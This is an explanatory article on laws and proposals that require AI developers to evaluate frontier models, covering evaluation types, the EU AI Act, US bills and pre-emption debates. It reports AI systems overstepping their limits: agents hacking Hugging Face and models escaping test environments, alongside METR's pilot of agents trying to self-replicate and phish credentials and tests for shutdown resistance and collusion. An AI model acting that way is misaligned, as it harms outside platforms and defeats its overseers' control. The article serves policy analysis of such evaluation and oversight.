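# Requiring AI developers to run specific evaluations

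## What is an evaluation mandate?

An evaluation mandate is a legal requirement that an AI developer test its models in a specified way or have someone else test them. These tests, called evaluations, are structured trials of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what others can stop it from doing. Most of the legislation targets frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which laws usually identify by how much computing was used to train them.

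Supporters often compare such a duty with the clinical trials that a drug maker must run before selling a drug. The purpose of the testing is similar, but a general-purpose model, unlike a drug, has no dose and no particular condition to treat. Convergence Analysis, a research group, remarked in a 2024 review of AI regulation that one person can use a model to write an essay while another uses the same model, potentially, to get instructions for a biological weapon. Somebody therefore has to decide what to test for, and much of the argument about mandates is over who that should be.

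### From task to score to judgement

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is a compact example. The institute (AISI) is part of the British government and has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. In many of its tests, a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. But these exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attack involves dozens of steps across many machines.

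AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" and divided the attack on it into 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. It estimated that the attack would take people 20 hours. It gave Mythos Preview access to the network, directed it to attack, and allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) for each of ten attempts. The model completed all 32 steps in three of the ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

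From these scores, AISI judged that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once somebody has let it into the network. AISI left open whether the model could break into a well-defended system, because the simulation had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The model's failure to complete a second simulation, built around industrial control equipment, was just as hard to interpret. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the result provides little evidence about its skill with the industrial part.

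*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides a test of this sort into the ability being tested, the task, the system under test and the conditions it runs in, the inputs, the criteria for a good answer, the metric, the baseline for comparison, and the analysis of the result. In the AI Security Institute's test, the metric is the number of steps completed and the baseline is other models' results. A change in any element can change the score. Performance was still rising when the token allowance ran out, so a larger allowance might have raised it further. When the institute later tested a newer saved version of the same model, Mythos Preview, the model solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three.

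Evaluators choose the task based on a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and how. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), written by professional test builders, begins its advice with the link between threat model and test design. Without that link, a developer can precisely measure an ability that no attacker needs.

### What evaluations measure

AISI's network attack is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do when somebody pushes it to do its best. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For instance, an evaluator could give the model an innocent maintenance job on a network with an open security hole and see whether it exploits the hole unasked. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) drew this distinction for policymakers, though they called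 the second kind "alignment evaluations". They wanted developers to look for models that pursue goals of their own, resist shutdown or collude with other AI systems. As a cautious rule of thumb for combining the two kinds, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it misbehaves.

Before releasing a model, developers train it to refuse certain requests and add filters to its inputs and outputs. A safeguard evaluation tests whether these protections hold against someone trying to get around them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) calls for companies to disclose safety evaluation results from both before and after the protections are added, and for regulation to require this. With only the later results, a reader cannot tell whether a model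 lacks a dangerous ability or has one that the protections block.

An uplift study measures how much a model helps people do a task, such as breaking into a test network. The experimenter gives one group the model and another group the usual resources without it, then compares how well they do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the reasoning behind such studies, arguing that a capability counts as dangerous only if access to it significantly raises the risk of harm above what people could cause without it. Carro and colleagues exclude uplift studies from their framework for capability tests because these studies need human participants and treat the model's help as an "intervention", as in a medical trial.

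Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability in a test through more computing time, better prompts, extra tools or further training. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets a usable standard by asking testers to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. A test that falls short of this can make the model look safer than it would be in an attacker's hands. Elicitation practice differs by risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which covers eight developers, records flexible token limits in cyber tests and scores based on five attempts at a task in tests on weapons of mass destruction.

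A threshold is a result, or a level of ability, at which a rule or a company policy requires some action. METR, a non-profit that designs safety evaluations, offers developers a template whose sample wording sets the unacceptable level for cyber offence at a model that can autonomously carry out attacks of a stated sophistication. Turning that wording into a number of steps on a particular simulated network is a separate task, and people can reasonably disagree about the result.

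### The parts of a mandate

An evaluation mandate has to specify who is responsible for testing, which model is tested, which test is used, when it is run and by whom, who sees the result, and what happens as a result. The European Commission's Code is a useful example because it covers each of these points. The Code is not itself a law; CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the Code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

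It matters which version of a model is tested, because a developer keeps many, with different tools, safeguards and amounts of training. AISI's second round with Mythos Preview shows how far apart two versions can score. In the European Commission's Code, "the model" covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including those with few or no safeguards. The Code calls for a full assessment before release and lighter tests at set points during development and afterwards, and gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Shevlane and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that regulation could set a minimum testing time and guarantee outsiders a share of it.

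Shevlane and colleagues distinguished between tests run by the developer's own staff, by outside researchers to whom the developer gives access, and by external auditors who deliver a verdict on whether to deploy. They considered internal testing irreplaceable because staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it. The Code accordingly keeps internal testing and adds independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. "Independent" means free of financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models, receives the results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can examine the model's behaviour as well as its scores. The public gets a summary where one is needed to deal with the risk.

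Mandates differ most in strictness over what a developer must do after seeing the result. Under the Code, a developer may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable; otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model, add protections and assess again. But the developer sets its own criteria for "acceptable" and justifies them to the AI Office.

### Four levels of demand

Legislators can ask for much or little under the one word "evaluation". Suppose a parliament worries that AI models will help criminals mount cyberattacks. It might pass any of these clauses:

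1. A developer must publish the results of whatever tests it has run of its model's ability to help with cyberattacks.
2. A developer must evaluate its model for the risk of cyberattacks, by a method of its own choosing, and report what it finds.
3. A developer must run its model ten times against a simulated network that the regulator supplies, with a fixed token allowance, and report the number of steps completed.
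4. A developer may not release its model until it has run that test and either scored below a set number of steps or shown that its safeguards keep users from drawing on the ability.

The disclosure clause is easy to meet but reveals little, because a developer that ran no cyber tests has nothing to publish. It can still be made more specific without dictating any test, as in the proposal that developers publish figures from before and after safeguards are applied.

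If the developer is free to choose the method, it must address the risk but can decide how thoroughly to test for it. The Code mostly takes this approach. It requires every signatory to assess four risks, including cyber offence, but lets them choose among question sets, attacks by hired experts, simulations, uplift studies and other methods, provided the work is state of the art. Article 55 of the AI Act calls for "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the Act adds little about what such an evaluation should contain. The paper also gives the usual defence of this restraint, which is that evaluation is so technical, changeable and tied to each system's design that detailed rules would be fragile and quickly become outdated.

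A prescribed evaluation, as in the third clause, lets a regulator compare scores because every developer's model is tested on the same network under the same conditions. But the prescribed test can quickly become outdated. AISI expects that test networks without defences will soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart, and it plans to build harder ones. A statute that named AISI's simulation The Last Ones in the spring of 2026 would have needed an amendment almost at once.

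The last clause is a release gate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a developed version, in which regulators decide whether to authorise deployment based on independent tests and can order more testing, more protections or further training if the tests do not show acceptable safety. Experts are cautious about what passing such tests proves. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes AISI's position that evaluations cannot at present act as a "certification" of safety. It also reports a disagreement about who should bear the burden of proof. Righetti, one of the analysts it discusses, assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to provide affirmative evidence that it is safe, as other high-risk industries do. They concede that this evidence would ideally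 explain how a system reaches its conclusions, which developers cannot yet do. A weak test that reveals no danger would make release more likely if policymakers had to prove danger, but would keep the model off the market if developers had to prove safety.

A law can fit more than one level. The Code lets developers choose their own test but requires them not to release a model whose risks they find unacceptable. This creates a kind of gate, though the developer both sets the standard and decides whether the model can be released.

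### Testing a model and auditing a company

An evaluation examines the model, while an audit, in the sense most useful here, examines whether the company has adequate procedures for handling risk and whether its staff follow them. An auditor might confirm that a developer ran its cyber tests on schedule, kept the logs and sent the results to the executive who signs off releases. A developer could do all of this and still have a model that can take over a corporate network. Conversely, AISI's scores don't show what Anthropic would do with them.

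The terms "evaluation" and "audit" are used inconsistently. Shevlane and colleagues use "external model audit" for an outside test of the model itself, and Convergence Analysis found Anthropic calling its deep safety evaluations "audits". This can make it unclear what a bill requires. One introduced in the British House of Lords would have required any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to let accredited third parties audit its "processes and systems". Convergence Analysis read this as an audit of the business that involved no model testing. The Code separates the two. Besides the model evaluations, a signatory must review its own safety framework for adequacy and adherence at least every 12 months once a model is on the market.

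### Where the idea came from

AI models were tested long before anyone proposed requiring it, and existing tests measured properties such as bias, truthfulness and toxicity. In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research non-profits, argued for extending this work to harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They addressed developers first, but added that in a mature system a risky training run could need approval from an external auditor or regulator.

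Anderljung and colleagues, whose affiliations included many of the same institutions, proposed a regulatory framework in the same year. They called for standards that say what developers must do, reporting that lets governments see what developers are building, and enforcement, which could extend to requiring a licence to deploy or even develop a frontier model. The first of their proposed standards was to assess models for dangerous capabilities. They acknowledged that evaluation methods were at an early stage and not yet standardised or objective enough, and that premature rules might entrench bad practice. They thought licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023.

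Convergence Analysis describes an early pilot by METR that gives an idea of the state of the art they had in mind. METR gave 12 tasks to four AI agents, built on GPT-4 and an early Claude, to see whether they could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. All four found a password stored in a file system, but none could trick a university student into giving up login details. One agent researched a different person with the same name and made an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page.

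In March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, reported on public comments for and against mandatory evaluations. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) cites the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, which thought it could be important to require developers to measure dangerous capabilities before training or deploying models far beyond the current best. The Centre for the Governance of AI wanted third-party audits of both models and company governance, before and after deployment. Business groups such as TechNet and the Business Roundtable opposed third-party requirements as premature or preferred self-assessment, and OpenAI argued that voluntary commitments should be enough for testing before release. NTIA supported requirements "where warranted". It acknowledged the lack of standards and the burden on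 small firms, but thought the costs were manageable and expected that requiring evaluations by law would lead to better ones.

Convergence Analysis found in 2024 that no major law then in force used AI-specific evaluations like METR's. It attributed this more to a lack of effective tests than to a lack of interest. Carro and colleagues, citing earlier research, credit the EU AI Act with the first government mandate for evaluations of general-purpose models.

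## What do current laws and proposals require developers to test?

As of early December 2026, most laws on frontier models require developers either to publish how they manage risk or to evaluate their models by methods of their own choosing. The main exception is China, where a detailed national standard specifies what to test. Elsewhere, tests set by a regulator and official permission to release a model appear mainly in bills and recommendations. Several of these laws and proposals fall between two of the four levels of demand described above (disclosure, evaluation by the developer's own method, prescribed evaluation and release gate).

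### The European duty to evaluate

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the clearest binding duty to test. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the frontier models. Their developers must evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, and must carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke the model into harmful behaviour. The Act doesn't specify a protocol, a number of attempts or a score at which a model becomes unacceptable, so developers largely decide how to evaluate their models.

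The duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

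European officials do not have to approve a model before its release, but they can take it off the market afterwards. The EU AI Act also does not require developers to hire outside evaluators. The voluntary Code of Practice includes that requirement, with exceptions.

### How rare such a duty is

In their working paper *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for comparable duties in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Japan and Kenya. They chose jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China. They counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the jurisdictions as of 30 July 2026. Only six are in binding law, and the rest are in guidance, strategies or bills that have not passed.

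By the paper's count, four of the six require someone to carry out an evaluation, but only two place that duty on the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 framework act. According to the paper's abstract, however, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. The two statements are hard to reconcile, so whether the Korean act imposes such a duty is probably best left open. Schwab and colleagues also note that the Korean act names no catastrophic danger, such as biological weapons, and that only the EU links assessment to enforceable follow-through.

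Seven of the governments in the study have each taken one of three other approaches. Britain, Japan and Canada have set up public bodies to evaluate models, and developers take part voluntarily. Britain's AI Security Institute runs some of the most demanding publicly known network attack tests, but it has no statutory mandate. Companies choose which models to submit, and the institute cannot require them to change a model that does badly. Singapore and India publish voluntary test methods.

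Australia and the United Arab Emirates rely on powers that public bodies already held in other roles, such as buyer or bank supervisor. New South Wales accounts for 13 of Australia's 25 evaluation provisions. The state's 2026 assessment framework includes questions about whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. These questions are unusually direct, but the framework is mandatory for state agencies and places no direct duty on developers.

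Government guidance can put pressure on companies even when it isn't legally binding. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that recipients of ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey". Still, of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on what it finds. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would create binding duties, but none has passed. The two Chilean experts the researchers consulted expected Chile's bill to go no further in its present form.

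The study also suggests that no binding law outside China names particular tests for general-purpose models. Across the 136 provisions, "safety testing" is the most common demand, with 21 mentions. In most cases, the text names the kind of test but not the benchmark, the threshold or what would count as failure. Uplift testing appears twice, in the EU's Code of Practice and in the AI Security Institute's published approach, neither of which is a statute. Article 55 comes closest among the binding laws with its reference to adversarial testing, but a developer could satisfy that wording with a week of hired experts typing hostile prompts or with months of automated attacks.

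### China's prescribed tests

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers whose public services could shape opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and register the algorithm. The accompanying national standard specifies question banks and pass rates. Providers are expected to complete the process before opening their services to the public.

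Much of this testing checks chatbots for prohibited output, including politically forbidden content and discrimination. The measures also don't cover models that a company develops or uses but doesn't offer to the public in China. China's experience shows that a state can prescribe tests for general-purpose models and apply them to a large market. It is much weaker evidence that a state could prescribe effective tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, the dangers that motivate most American and European proposals.

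### Published frameworks in American states

The United States has no federal statute that requires developers to evaluate frontier models, but three states have passed their own laws. California was first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. According to a California State Assembly committee, the law mainly requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it handles specified high-risk situations. The California Legislature says the developer must also send the state summaries of "any assessments" it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaches.

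SB 53 falls between requiring disclosure and requiring evaluation by the developer's own method. A developer must publish a framework and follow it, but it decides what to promise in it. For example, a developer that commits to ten rounds of expert attack must carry them out, but a vaguer commitment would require less of it.

The restraint in California's act is deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) names the design in its title: companies hold most of the expertise, so the state leaves risk management to them, makes them disclose the evidence and empowers public bodies to check their claims. The hope is that the disclosures will show later legislators what to require. Ziosi and colleagues do not want the act to be California's final law on the subject, and they expect the state to need a stronger evaluation system.

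New York and Illinois have followed California's model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, describes the three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the legal publisher Mondaq reported in April 2026. Illinois had enacted its law, SB 315, by October 2026.

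California added two laws about evaluators in 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither law requires developers to obtain an audit, so both fall below even the lowest level of demand. Schwab and colleagues observed a similar pattern abroad, where governments build the capacity to evaluate and postpone requiring evaluations. That order makes some sense, because developers couldn't comply with a duty to hire a licensed verifier before the state had licensed any.

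### California's plan for tests set by others

On 18 November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, presented a plan to add a requirement for independent testing. The plan, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is a report by the state's Government Operations Agency, which consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state itself should set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.

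Under California's proposal, licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their findings unredacted, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu Agency. Developers would lose control over the test method, but regulators would not write the tests either, so two IVOs could turn the same standard into quite different tests. Unless the state coordinated them, the results would lose some of the comparability that makes prescribed evaluations attractive.

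Accounts of the plan differ on whom it would cover. The governor's release describes standards that "all AI companies must follow", while UA.News reports that the baseline requirements would apply only to major developers of advanced models. The eventual bill will have to settle this, because a duty of continuous outside assessment would be much harder for a ten-person company to meet than for OpenAI.

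The plan relies on an emergency power, and neither account describes a routine permission to release a model. Officials could order a model's immediate shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control over it. The order would apply while a court reviewed it, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. Unlike a release gate, which delays every covered model before launch, this power would interrupt only the few models that alarmed officials, possibly after the harm had begun.

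CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further recommendations. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency. This is about as close as the plan comes to naming a particular test. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, and they would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days.

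Newsom's AI safety recommendations are not yet binding. Legislators can propose bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Bills before Congress

Federal proposals moved in the same direction in 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. The original version adds outside checks to California's approach. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow a framework that met minimum requirements, and undergo an annual independent compliance audit (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). The audit would not have to include new testing of the model.

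Developers with still higher revenue and spending would face ongoing assessments by licensed IVOs of whether their frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Like California's plan, it would allow emergency intervention, but it would let developers use their own evaluation methods instead of prescribing tests.

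LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their successors with little human involvement. Its full text had not been published by the end of November.

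*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two stronger proposals: the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department establish a system of evaluations for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before each release.

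Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy advanced systems unless they comply with the programme's demands. The bill requires developers to participate but sets no score that a model must achieve, so a model with alarming results could in principle go on sale while Congress considered what to do with the findings.

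*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a bill that Anthropic has drafted and circulated privately among members of Congress. The largest developers would have to test their models for serious risks, and registered outside evaluators would regularly review both the companies and their models. Only the Commerce Department could block a model, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm. The harm would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and result from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The main difference from Schiff's MONITOR Act is who bears the burden of proof. Schiff's bill would make an unproven model wait for approval, whereas Anthropic's draft would let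 it launch unless the government made its case in court.

Every pending bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their proposals in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers following the November elections. That improves the prospects of a stricter bill, but President Trump can still veto it.

### Whether federal law will displace state law

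The most disputed part of the federal bills is pre-emption. The American constitution lets Congress override state laws on the same subject, and Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes some exceptions, including generally applicable law and protections for minors. The ban would very probably cover California's plan for compulsory verification by IVOs, since that would be a new auditing obligation.

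Trahan's revision replaces this with "floor" pre-emption, under which federal law would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. Hashim and colleagues write that none of the three leading federal proposals now overrides stronger state laws, which they consider a striking change in what is politically acceptable. As recently as June, a bipartisan House draft proposed suspending state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

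The industry says companies need one set of rules. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that conflicting state requirements fall hardest on small firms and may drive some services out of a state. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his view that the goal is a harmonised national approach, not pre-emption for its own sake.

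In November 2025, the chief economist of CCIA, a tech trade group, estimated that federal pre-emption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Under CCIA's assumptions, about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is of little use for judging evaluation mandates, which would fall on a handful of developers that can easily afford lawyers in several states.

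Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied on the same panel that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to work from. He accepted a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines but objected to freezing state law, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Ordinary legal doctrine would then resolve any direct conflict between state and federal duties.

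The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without a statute. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI rules by implication. EPIC disputes that a president or an agency has the power to do this.

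Political pressure has worked faster than litigation. A bill from Fiefia would have required large developers in Utah to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but died in the state senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader there that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC complained that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements.

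Under floor pre-emption, somebody would have to decide when a state law is "more protective", which could be difficult. A state law that requires the same test twice as often is clearly more protective. But suppose federal law required continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, who could choose the best current methods, while a state required a particular cyber test that had since become too easy. The state's rule would look stricter but might protect people less.

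### Testing by agreement

American developers currently let the federal government test their models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which has since become the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The June 2026 executive order on AI and the August framework for testing models' hacking ability also rely on voluntary participation. The joint statement on independent evaluation that nearly 30 countries have backed creates no duty for any developer either.

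On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that month that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, but Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hiring an auditor does not guarantee that a model will be evaluated.

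Such arrangements can bind developers more in practice than they do in law. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which implies that developers already seek something like official approval. A company that depends on government contracts and goodwill has reason to cooperate. But if the government refuses approval, the company has no published standard to cite in contesting the decision, and a later administration could drop the practice without asking Congress.

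### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Duty related to testing | Level of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law; duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Evaluate with state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing | Developer's own method |
| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Complete a security assessment, with tests set out in a national standard | Prescribed evaluation and, in practice, release gate |
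| California SB 53 | Law since September 2025 | Publish and follow a risk framework; send the state summaries of assessments | Between disclosure and developer's own method |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Transparency, safety framework and incident reports | Close to SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted by October 2026 | Transparency, safety framework and incident reports | Close to SB 53 |
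| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in 2026 | None on developers; the laws set up verifiers and an auditor register | None |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | House bill, July 2026 | Follow a framework; annual audit; IVO assessments for the largest developers | Developer's own method, with emergency powers |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Summary of 19 November 2026; no full text by the end of that month | Take part in evaluations under a new federal regulator | Depends on the text; government could block models |
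| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Take part in evaluations under a new federal regulator | Towards prescribed evaluation; government could block models |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Obtain approval before release | Release gate |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill, September 2025 | Take part in a federal evaluation programme before deployment | Release gate based on participation |
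| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Test for serious risks; submit to outside review | Developer's own method, with blocking by court order |
| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | California recommendation, November 2026 | Undergo tests that licensed IVOs derive from state standards | Prescribed evaluation, with emergency shutdown |
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary | Give the government access for testing | No legal demand |
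| White House accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | Hire an external auditor | No legal demand |
| Joint statement on independent evaluation | Statement backed by nearly 30 countries | None on developers | No legal demand |

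## Why require evaluations rather than leave them to developers?

Most leading developers already test their models, and some do it thoroughly. To justify a mandate, its supporters have to show that without one, developers would test too little or disclose too little of what they find. Supporters make five main arguments, which don't all support the same kind of mandate.

### Harm to outsiders

A model can seriously harm people who neither built nor bought it. If its developer pays only part of the cost of that harm, it will tend to spend less on looking for the danger than the people at risk would want. Economists call the cost that falls on others an externality. On this argument, the state should require testing that developers don't have enough incentive to do themselves.

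The events of 2026 support the first premise. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. California's announcement of its November plan refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms (*California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, Random Lengths News, 2026). However, some of the most prominent attacks happened while developers were testing their agents' hacking ability, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. A law that required more such tests would also have to specify how to contain them.

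The second premise is less certain, because courts can make developers pay. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November to hold it responsible for its agents' attacks, CalMatters reports. A voluntary audit can reduce a company's liability for AI harms under one of the state's new auditing laws, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. If liability worked well enough, developers would pay for good testing to avoid lawsuits. Anderljung and colleagues leave open whether liability could replace regulation in some contexts. It is least likely to do so for the worst harms, because no company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic and a lawsuit starts only after the damage.

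### The price of caution

Thorough testing takes time and money, and a bad result may delay a release. Customers can't easily tell how well a company has tested. A developer that tests thoroughly is therefore at a disadvantage to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to test less, even if all of them would prefer that everyone tested well. A rule that binds every competitor removes this disadvantage.

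The best-known example is Anthropic's pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The company made the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for handling dangerous capabilities, and dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

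But a pledge to pause concerns what a company does after a test, and Anthropic kept testing. The index praises its evaluations of whether models can do AI research or scheme against their developers. The retreat is better evidence that companies won't bind themselves to act on bad results than that they won't look for them. It therefore supports a rule that makes release depend on test results more directly than one that only requires testing.

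National law also can't remove foreign competition. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on verifiable terms. An American mandate would bind Anthropic and OpenAI equally, but not a Chinese developer that sold nothing in America. This objection is weaker against evaluations than against pauses, because a few weeks of testing delays a developer much less than an indefinite pause. Developers can also return to voluntary restraint. After the summer's attacks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to slow development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), but no law stops the company from changing its mind again.

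### What only developers can see

Anderljung and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict a new model's capabilities, so dangerous capabilities may go unnoticed without intensive testing. The developer has the model, the test logs and the staff who understand them. If disclosure is voluntary, officials see only what the developer chooses to share, and the developer has a reason to choose favourable results. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, complained that industry cannot be left to "grade its own homework". On this argument, the law should require developers to find out what their models can do and share what they find.

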